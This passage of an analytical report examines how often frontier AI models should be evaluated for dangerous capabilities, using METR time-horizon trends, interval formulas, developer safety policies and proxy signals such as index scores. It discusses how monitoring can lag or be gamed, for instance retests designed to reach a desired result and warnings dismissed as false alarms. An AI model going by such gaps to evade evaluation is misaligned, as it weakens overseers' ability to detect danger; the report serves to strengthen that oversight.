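These delays come on top of the response time. If one level of danger equals one doubling of the horizon, a delay of 0.5 steps is 1.8 months and a delay of 1.5 steps is 5.4 months. The 2.5-month interval would shrink to 0.7 months with the shorter delay and become negative with the longer one. The conversion is only an illustration, because Bova and colleagues did not define their levels by task length.

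Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between dangers close to the current models' level and dangers around the threshold. If evaluators concentrate on the current level, their estimates fall further behind as models improve. If they test only around the threshold, they can't see the models approaching it, and may cut spending because nothing seems to be happening. In the February example, evaluators would need tasks near 12 hours to measure the growth and tasks near 167 hours to detect a crossing.

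They also simulate a company that funds its first tests generously, then spends less and less on new ones under competitive pressure. The estimates get more accurate until the AI outgrows the early tests, and then the error rises suddenly just past the threshold. Accurate estimates for weaker models are therefore little reason to lengthen the interval unless evaluators have kept adding harder tests.

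The model omits much of what evaluators need to set a schedule. It doesn't include response time, and it assumes the AI faces the available tests at every step, so it can't show what happens when evaluators skip a few months. It also rules out false alarms, although a measured time horizon can be too high. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real dangers don't fit on one scale and that they could not infer the sensitivity of real evaluations from published results. Evaluators can use the model to see why weak tests require an earlier start, but not to calculate how much earlier.

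### Costs and false alarms

METR's protocol estimated that one evaluation would cost under $2 million. Ten a year would cost up to $20 million, and METR thought that much more than this might become a significant expense for the smallest leading developers. Ten a year is about one every five weeks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by 26% in that time. If each evaluation takes a month, a team has hardly any time left to build new tasks.

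Engineers face a similar choice with equipment that fails unnoticed, such as a standby generator. Frequent inspections cost money, but a fault may go undetected for a long time if inspections are rare. Suppose each test costs c, the chance of a fault is λ per month, and each month of an undetected fault costs v. A fault waits half an interval for the next inspection on average, so the monthly cost is about

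c / I + λ × v × I / 2,

which is lowest when I = √(2c / (λv)). With c at $2 million, λ at 5% and v at $100 million (the last two are invented), the best interval is 0.9 months. If each test cost four times as much, the best interval would only double. A moderate rise in the price of an evaluation is therefore a weak reason to test much less often.

The formula doesn't fully apply here, because it assumes a generator is equally likely to fail every month. The chance that a model crosses the threshold is tiny when the threshold is eight doublings away and rises as the horizon approaches it, so tests should become more frequent over time. The harm from a month of undetected danger is also difficult to quantify when it might be irreversible. Setting a limit on the chance of crossing the threshold without warning avoids having to quantify that harm.

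Frequent tests also produce more false reports of a crossing. If errors were independent and each evaluation had a 5% chance of a false report, ten evaluations would have a 40% chance of at least one. METR's errors are not independent, however, because they come largely from the choice of tasks. Repeating the same tests every month therefore measures growth in the time horizon fairly well but does little to correct errors in its estimated length.

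An alarm based on the upper bound of a horizon estimate can go off very early. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. With an equally uncertain measurement, an alarm set for an upper bound of 167 hours would go off at a central estimate of 30 hours. If that central estimate were correct and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the alarm would come almost nine months before the horizon reached 167 hours.

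How disruptive an early alarm is depends on what the developer does next. METR's protocol recommended very conservative thresholds but a mild first response, often a pause to develop more thorough tests before adopting expensive safeguards. This makes false alarms tolerable, provided the developer actually pauses. METR acknowledged that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants, and suggested that independent experts, and where possible the public, should scrutinise them.

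Bova and colleagues describe the same temptation at an earlier stage, when a warning arrives close to a deadline. People may dismiss it as a false alarm and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. A long series of false alarms would make the warning easier to dismiss. Agreeing in advance on how to treat unclear results helps. Under METR's protocol, if the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of each task, the evaluator either runs all the tasks again or treats the model as above the threshold. Anyone who keeps rerunning the tasks has to correct for stopping at a favourable moment, since otherwise the model might eventually pass by luck.

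### How much the inputs matter

The inputs are too uncertain to justify an interval as precise as 2.5 months. The table shows the intervals, in months, that result from changing one input at a time in the February example. Except where stated, α is 5% and the trend is treated as certain to continue.

| Input and its value in the example | Changed to | Longest interval | Changed to | Longest interval |
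|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold horizon, 167 hours | 80 hours | −1.0 | 1,440 hours | 12.4 |
| Doubling time, 3.6 months | 1.9 months | −1.0 | 7 months | 9.6 |
| Current horizon, 12 hours | 24 hours | −0.8 | 6 hours | 5.7 |
| Internal lead, 2 months | 6 months | −1.5 | none | 4.5 |
| Response time, 3 months | 6 months | −0.5 | 1 month | 4.5 |
| Accepted chance, 5% | 1% | −0.1 | 10% | 3.8 |

The threshold matters most, followed by the doubling time. METR reached a similar view in its 2024 protocol. It asked for only 95% confidence in a model's score because most of the uncertainty would probably be about whether the threshold was in the right place, so more precise scores would add little.

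Better measurement is still worthwhile. Halving the error in the estimate of the current horizon lengthens the interval from 2.5 to 4.7 months, slightly more than cutting the response time by two months would. The extra time comes entirely from ruling out some of the earliest crossings, and the central forecast does not change.

The objection about false precision is correct that the estimate of 2.5 months can't be defended over two or three. But a plausible change to any one of the six inputs makes the interval negative, which is more useful to know than the exact figure. An evaluator in this position should tell the developer to prepare the safeguards now, whatever the date of the next test.

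When the threshold is far away, a simpler rule may be enough. METR's 2024 protocol included one, based on an earlier method of calculating a model's time horizon. If the horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that using the model, or increasing its effective compute up to fourfold, would pose a greater than 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour on METR's later measure in February 2025, so the rule was of little use for the best models after that.

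Another simple rule is to test twice per doubling time, or every 1.8 months when the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon then grows by a factor of about 1.4 between tests. This rule doesn't require a threshold or an internal lead, so evaluators who disagree about when danger begins can still agree on a schedule. The interval also shortens when evaluators detect faster growth.

This rule works badly close to the threshold. At a horizon of 83 hours, one doubling below the 167-hour threshold, an evaluator following it would wait another 1.8 months. But the central estimate for crossing the threshold is only 3.6 months away, and the internal lead and response time together require five months, so the developer should already have acted.

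The full formula has the opposite weakness. At a horizon of one hour, and assuming the trend is certain to continue, it permits almost 14 months without a test, while the half-doubling rule requires seven tests in that time. Fourteen months is far too long to go without checking whether the trend still holds. The best measured horizon rose from under 10 minutes to about an hour in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an evaluator testing every 14 months could have missed the whole change.

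Using the shorter of the two intervals corrects both weaknesses but requires more tests. A single pair of results would also rarely show whether the trend had changed, because half a doubling is less than the error of 0.7 doublings assumed earlier for measured growth between tests. Far from the threshold, a limit of one full doubling would halve the number of tests and make real growth easier to distinguish from noise. In the February example, the half-doubling limit would shorten the wait for the next evaluation from 2.5 months to 1.8, but allowing for a break in the trend already shortens it to about a week.

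## Comparing written evaluation schedules with the pace of growth

Most written schedules leave more time between tests than the 2.5 months allowed in the February example. Anthropic reports on its models' risks every three to six months, companies that follow the European Union's code of practice update their reports every six months, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in a year.

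### What sets off a test

Developers and lawmakers have tied tests to releases, multiples of training compute, the calendar, material changes in a model or its use, and forecasts. Most policies combine several of these triggers.

OpenAI schedules its evaluations mainly around releases. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework calls for testing every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance, and existing models whose conditions of use change so much that the old results no longer apply. None of these rules sets a maximum interval between tests, and OpenAI decides what counts as a substantial advance.

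California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses releases as a trigger. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

The Californian law also covers developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. The law sets a deadline for the summary but not for the testing, so a developer that tested nothing that quarter would have little to report.

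The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it assess a model fully before putting it on the market, and again if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the model's risks. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. They update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or they will release a more capable one within a month.

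Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not the company has released a new model.

| Policy or law | Triggers | Longest gap it fixes | Horizon growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | calendar, release, material change | 6 months | 3.2 times |
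| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | release, material change | none | no limit |
| EU code, July 2025 | release, calendar, material change | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| California SB 53 | release, material change, calendar | 3 months by default, for summaries only | 1.8 times |
| Illinois SB 315 | calendar | 12 months | 10 times |

Illinois's yearly audits are far too infrequent to warn that a model is about to cross a capability threshold. If the trend continues from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, the longest task horizon will be about 850 hours, or five working months, when the audits become compulsory. A yearly audit can still check whether a developer kept to its own, faster schedule. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party makes this kind of check about once a year, reviewing whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

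### Why compute multiples fell out of use

The first safety policies tied tests to effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required a new evaluation after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 required one after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added a three-month limit to catch improvements made after the main training run.

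How often these rules call for a test depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a multiple m after

12 × ln m / ln g months.

Anthropic's current policy gives an example of ordinary progress in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it would in two years of ordinary progress.

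| Increase that sets off a test | Months at the ordinary pace | Months at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 | 4.9 |

At the ordinary pace of progress, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would nearly always have reached the three-month limit before the compute limit. The compute rule was a backup for when progress sped up.

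Anthropic extended the calendar limit from three months to six in October 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. The company concluded that the three-month limit had made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. This is reasonable, because a rushed test that misses an ability gives no warning. The drawback of a longer limit also looked modest. At seven months per doubling, the long-run rate that METR published five months later, the horizon grows 1.8-fold in six months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it grows that much in three, so Anthropic would now need a three-month limit to keep the same growth between tests.

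The 2023 policy also required a safety buffer, so a model that passed its tests was supposed to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. Tests were due after every fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 in reserve, or 2.2 months at the ordinary pace. That is shorter than the three-month response time assumed in the February example.

In any case, Anthropic could not show that it had the buffer. It admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish a buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict the distance to a threshold. It replaced the fixed multiple with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change its models' abilities. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

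The same revision weakened the closest thing to a threshold horizon in any of these policies. Anthropic had tested for autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and a model's success was supposed to trigger stricter safeguards. From October 2024, success would only prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that abilities at that level required the stricter standard. Anthropic made this change before any model had clearly reached the threshold, which had looked cautious in 2023. Thirteen months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of almost five hours.

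Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, also dropped the fourfold trigger. Raw training compute would have been a poor guide to the speed-up that followed at Anthropic, since METR found that faster growth in compute had not caused it. Effective compute should capture better algorithms, but only if the developer can estimate how much those algorithms help during training.

Even so, the old rule, unlike the calendar, would have automatically shortened the interval between evaluations when progress sped up. At twice the ordinary pace, a fourfold increase takes 3.8 months, so it would have triggered an evaluation well before the six-month limit. Anthropic gave up this trigger, the only one that worked this way, nine months before it determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold of doubled progress.

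### How well the calendar covers unreleased models

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest one can be seven months out of date when the next appears, which is long enough for the task horizon to grow almost fourfold.

Two exceptions shorten the wait. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The second rule improves on testing at release because it also covers models that the company never intends to sell. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one.

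The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and one unreleased model, Model 2. By October, Anthropic had also finished training Model 3 and Model 4. The next regular report is due by February 2027, so outsiders may wait four months or more to read about Model 4 unless Anthropic invokes one of the exceptions.

Outside review adds to the delay. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it concerned. At 3.6 months per doubling, the task horizon doubles in that time. The policy sets a faster schedule for compulsory reviews. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, an outside expert must review any significantly redacted report covering that model. Anthropic must send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it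 to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days.

All of this is voluntary. Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a regulator enforcing that framework could not hold Anthropic to its 30-day rule for internal models.

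### Which rules require a forecast

A company that signs the EU code has to make an explicit forecast. It divides each severe risk into tiers and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company has to justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made jointly with other companies.

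This allows many kinds of evidence. A fitted time-horizon trend would qualify, and so would a survey of the company's staff if the company explained why it trusted the answers. The poll of METR staff described earlier suggests that such a survey can be off by most of a doubling within a year.

The larger weakness is that the code does not connect the estimate to the next test. Companies choose their trigger points separately, and have to review the framework that contains the estimate only once a year. However, a company that gives a full probability distribution already has most of what it needs to set the interval, because it could put that distribution straight into the interval formula.

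Google DeepMind's framework requires a forecast, though not a date. Its 2025 text replaced the sixfold compute rule with early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold. Reaching the threshold is supposed to signal that a model may become dangerous before the company next runs the tests, so setting it requires an estimate of how far models will improve in the meantime. Suppose the danger begins at a task horizon of 167 hours and the tests are six months apart. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold has to be 53 hours. If the company also needs three months to respond, it has to be 30 hours. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less safe when growth speeds up, even if the tests are as good as before.

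A forecast can trigger safeguards at Anthropic. The company considers its threshold for automated research met if three conditions hold. First, it observes *or expects* progress twice as fast as it would otherwise predict, and also twice as fast as the highest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Second, automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Third, the trend will likely lead to even greater acceleration.

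Anthropic narrowed this definition in July 2026. The threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The reasoning is that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution and so prevent runaway progress. But a chip shortage could then keep a powerful research agent from meeting the threshold until the shortage ended, when progress might jump. An evaluator should therefore estimate AI's contribution separately from the overall pace.

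Anthropic relied on the word "expect" for its determination in November. The policy does not specify how likely the doubling has to be or how soon, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead of the measurements the determination was. Crossing the threshold also has limited practical consequences because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, it commits the company to pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are not hard commitments.

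### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI forecast that its models would cross a cybersecurity threshold and later announced that they had, which is rare among developers. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model removes existing obstacles to cyber operations at scale, either by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish or by automating the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

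In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated 18 November, OpenAI rated the model below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On 5 February 2026, 79 days later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to that model's system card. On 1 September, 208 days after that, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

The forecast was right, but "near future" could have meant six weeks or a year and a half, so nobody could have used it to set a test date. OpenAI would also have had trouble giving a date, because it kept changing its tests. It introduced a simulated network for models to attack in April 2025, replaced many of its hacking challenges in July, expanded the network from two scenarios to five in August, and used a new combination of three evaluations in November. These changes made the tests harder and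 more realistic, but they left no consistent series of scores to extrapolate.

The three evaluations could also rule out the High level more easily than confirm it. OpenAI regarded excellent results on all of them as necessary but not sufficient, since none included a defended network whose staff might notice the attack. As models approached the top scores, the decision increasingly depended on judgement. That probably explains why OpenAI acted as a precaution in February without waiting for proof.

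Fixed intervals would have done badly here. Suppose an outside evaluator had tested OpenAI's released models on 18 November 2025 and then at regular intervals, and could have recognised each level only from the day OpenAI announced it:

| Interval | High recognised | Critical recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 days late | 78 days late |
| 6 months | 102 days late | 78 days late |
| 12 months | 286 days late | 78 days late |

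The yearly evaluator would have found a company below High at one test and at Critical at the next. Testing every three months would not have helped with the Critical level, because the August test would have fallen two weeks before the announcement. An evaluator with access to unreleased models could have examined GPT-6 Astra in August. That early test would have been necessary because the safeguards for a Critical model are due before the model is finished.

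The step between OpenAI's levels took less than seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks implies that the cyber horizon grew 2.7-fold over that period. OpenAI does not define its levels in hours, so this figure does not measure the gap between them. The seven-month interval does suggest that a developer may have little more than half a year to finish the safeguards for one level if it starts building them only after reaching the level below.

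### Assessing the company instead of the model

METR began to move away from model-by-model testing in late 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025) proposed combining METR's periodic company assessments into a public judgement on the whole industry's risk of losing control of AI. The evidence would include capability tests of the most advanced models, observed real-world effects, information requested from the companies, and extrapolation. Extrapolation is necessary if an assessment has to remain valid until the next one.

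The first such assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main advantage of such assessments is that a company can't postpone them by delaying a release or avoid them by keeping a model internal. Unlike a test of a single model, they can also account for how a company uses several models together and how closely it monitors them.

Evaluations require skilled evaluators, and there are too few of them. METR said it could make good use of about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, but money seems not to be the main obstacle. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had trouble hiring enough researchers even after raising funds. If the number of evaluators grows more slowly than the number of models and companies that need them, the interval between assessments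 will lengthen when it needs to shorten to keep up with horizon growth.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in her own name, raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If so, evaluators who assess a company every six months cannot promise that it will be safe for the next six, but they can state what they expect and which new evidence would make them return early.

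In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR objected, among other things, that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. An auditor who checked only for full automation would have approved the report and missed the danger posed by the earlier speedup.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a six-person team from METR would have access similar to that of employees. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools, and staff may talk to its members as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Its access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

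METR has the highest of the three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

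Embedded evaluators can measure unreleased models, so the internal lead drops out of the interval formula. In the February example, that alone lengthens the permissible interval from 2.5 to 4.5 months. Embedded evaluators could also save some of the weeks that outsiders spend obtaining data, and might notice an unexpected jump between formal assessments. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly argued that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture and are better placed to raise the alarm.

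Six researchers can read only part of what a company of Anthropic's size produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He would judge the arrangement by whether the team grows as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it without such reservations, as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

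Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's access depends on company policy, as Mother Jones points out. An evaluator who can lose access has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody mentions the possibility. CNA reports that researchers had already worried about AI companies using such access, along with limits on publication, to influence independent reviews.

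Personal ties are another concern. During METR's investigation of Anthropic's research, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors. The researcher declined, and METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the project. In May, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no money from the companies, but it uses the access and tokens they provide for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Losing them would therefore hurt more than one project.

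None of this shows that METR has softened a conclusion, and METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice. Anthropic's redactions are the stronger reason for doubt, because outsiders have to trust METR's account of whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Using evaluators from several organisations would help, because they could check one another's reading of the same confidential data. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

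Dario Amodei now wants to make such access a legal requirement. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises the proposal Amodei published on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would run their own tests, and regulators could block training as well as release. Anthropic had just postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards.

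Under that proposal, the first assessment would come before the model exists, so the evaluator would have to rely on a forecast.

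## Monitoring between full evaluations and after the task suite saturates

Evaluators should update a forecast made before a model existed as soon as they have evidence about the model itself, but a full evaluation is often too slow to provide that evidence. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and a saturated suite can't establish an upper bound on it. In the meantime, evaluators can watch indicators that require fewer resources or are available earlier.

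The earliest indicator is perplexity during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A developer can track it before anyone has built an agent around the model. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using it to pace AI development. But figures from different companies are comparable only if they use the same test text, and perplexity doesn't directly indicate the length of tasks an agent could complete.

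Developers can also report how much their own staff use agents. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, while the task horizon grows by only about a fifth in a month. Usage doesn't measure ability, since researchers may have got used to running more agents at once, but a rise in usage is a reason to look more closely.

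### Converting an index score into a time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to convert, because researchers can compare it with the horizons of models that METR has already measured. By Naam's account, about five points on the index went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. If a model with horizon h₁ scores E₁ and a newer model scores E₂, the newer model's estimated horizon is

h₂ = h₁ × 2^((E₂ − E₁) / k),

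where k is the number of points per doubling, here about 5.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166. The four-point difference is 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.74. If the rule also holds for the 50% horizon, METR's strictest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, implies a horizon of about 20 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The figure reported in November was about 40 hours, twice as long. METR's middle figure, 71 hours, implies 124 hours, which is much too high. The choice of starting horizon therefore mattered more than the conversion, though METR's change of task suite may explain part of either error.

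The number of points per doubling hardly matters for a small rise in the index but matters a great deal for a large one:

| Rise in the index | Growth at 4 points per doubling | At 5 points | At 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 points | 2.4 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 points | 5.7 times | 4.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 20 points | 32 times | 16 times | 10 times |

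An evaluator who has both numbers for several models can fit a line of log₂ h against E. The standard error of the predicted horizon for a new model, in doublings, is then

SE = s × √(1 + 1/n + (E − Ē)² / Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)²),

where n is the number of models, Ē their average score and s the typical scatter around the line. Suppose ten models score 140, 142 and so on up to 158, with a scatter of half a doubling (all invented). For a new model in the middle of that range, the 95% interval extends a factor of 2.3 either way. For a model that scores 166, it extends a factor of 3.1.

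Even the wider interval assumes that the line stays straight above a score of 158. Converting a score beyond the measured range into a horizon therefore adds a second extrapolation to the one over time. METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours, so for most of 2026 nobody could check the rule against longer horizons. The line could bend there because, as Lewis noted, one point on a capability score does not always represent the same improvement.

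A single index also hides differences between kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). At five points per doubling, the overall scores imply that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 32% longer, while the software scores imply that it is 34% shorter, a difference of one full doubling. The software score is the better guide to METR's horizon because most of METR's tasks are software tasks.

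Either score may exaggerate progress on work that a computer can't easily check. Epoch AI found faster growth mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that this faster growth may not extend to other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

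The growth rate is again more reliable than the level. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.7 months. Epoch AI's 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months. Both are close to METR's 3.6 months, so the index can show roughly whether growth is continuing even when the converted hours are doubtful.

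### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR (2026) proposed a measure that doesn't depend on having tasks long enough for agents to fail. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it improves something exactly as much as a human would with the same money. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so at some budget the two are equal. If A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x dollars, in per cent, and c is what a human needs to achieve 1%, the expenditure horizon x* satisfies

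A(x*) = x* / c.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, which METR (2026) describes as a small-scale version of pretraining. Contestants try to train a language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

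METR then ran agents six times, starting from a March 2026 record and spending up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, at which point an agent had made training about 1.3% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. A person would be expected to achieve 4% for $10,000.

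Unlike task length, the expenditure horizon captures partial success and the cost of experiments. On a pass-or-fail task, an agent that gets most of the way scores the same as one that achieves nothing. The expenditure horizon counts an improvement of even half a per cent, so METR can distinguish two models with fewer runs. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the total cost in most runs. An agent with a long time horizon may still do little to speed up AI research if it needs far more computing power than a person to find the same improvement.

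Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, which METR explains with a model of apple picking. An agent can reach only some of the apples, and the first run has already picked many of them by the time the second starts. The same applies to successive models. By April 2026, contestants had credited four recent speedrun records to AI agents, so an agent that starts from a later record may look weaker than it is.

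The expenditure horizon can still be undefined for a very strong agent. If the agent's returns no longer fall faster than a human's, there may be no budget at which the human catches up. METR notes that if this were true across AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

The dollar figures are rough. If 1% of human progress costs $5,000 rather than $2,500, an agent whose gains level off at 1.5% has an expenditure horizon of $7,500 rather than $3,750. The ratio between two such agents' horizons stays the same, so the measure is better for comparing models than for setting a danger threshold in dollars. METR tested agents working alone, but developers mostly use them alongside people. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun.

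Newer models probably do better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a related speedrun. Each run used eight H200 chips, and some lasted eight days. In the paper's results, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of a fixed gap, Claude Opus 5 54%, and Claude Opus 4.8 39%. These percentages are not expenditure horizons, and the runs differed greatly in length. Such a test is also expensive. An evaluator could use it to supplement a full evaluation, but would need something quicker to decide when to start one.

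### When to bring the next evaluation forward

A practical retest rule keeps the latest permissible date from the interval formula and brings the evaluation forward if any of three things happens:

- A new model's index score is at least 2.5 points above that of the last fully evaluated model. At five points per doubling, this is half a doubling.
- A developer reports an unexpected jump in an unreleased model's abilities.
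- A new model scores well above the trend for its release date, by more than the usual scatter.

At 14 points a year, ordinary growth reaches the 2.5-point trigger in about two months. The trigger is most useful when growth isn't steady. Suppose an evaluator, as in the February example, has a best horizon of 12 hours, a threshold of 167 hours, and a full evaluation due 2.5 months after the measured model's release. One month after that release, another company releases a model that scores 3.5 points higher, when ordinary growth would have added only 1.2 points.

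The converted horizon is 12 × 2^(3.5/5), or 19.5 hours, which leaves 3.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the central crossing date is now 11.2 months away. If the conversion adds an error of 0.3 doublings to the existing uncertainty, the standard deviation is 3.8 months, and the chance of a crossing reaches 5% after 4.9 months. Because the internal lead and the response time total five months, the evaluation should start immediately, a month and a half earlier than planned.

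A departure from the trend also casts doubt on the doubling time. If the jump means the horizon now doubles every 1.9 months, the central crossing date is only 5.9 months away. The developer would then have to start preparing its safeguards before it has the result.

The index is too noisy to replace scheduled evaluations. If each score has a standard error of one point (an invented figure), the difference between two scores has a standard error of 1.4. The 2.5-point trigger would then go off about 4% of the time for a model no better than the last one, half the time for a model half a doubling better, and 96% of the time for a model a full doubling better. A high score should therefore bring an evaluation forward, but a low one should never postpone it. Postponing is also risky because a modest overall score can hide a stronger one in software, as GPT-6 Astra's overall lead over Claude Fable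 5.1 shows.

The second trigger needs a definition agreed in advance, because a developer that expected a large jump can truthfully say that nothing unexpected happened. The 2.5-point limit would also work for internal models, and embedded evaluators could check that the developer applies it.

### The gap in the public record in 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR published its next trend update, by Kinniment and colleagues, 196 days later, on 20 November. Its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol varied too much with the scoring rule to serve as an interim update. In early September, METR's tracker still presented TH1.1 as its current suite.

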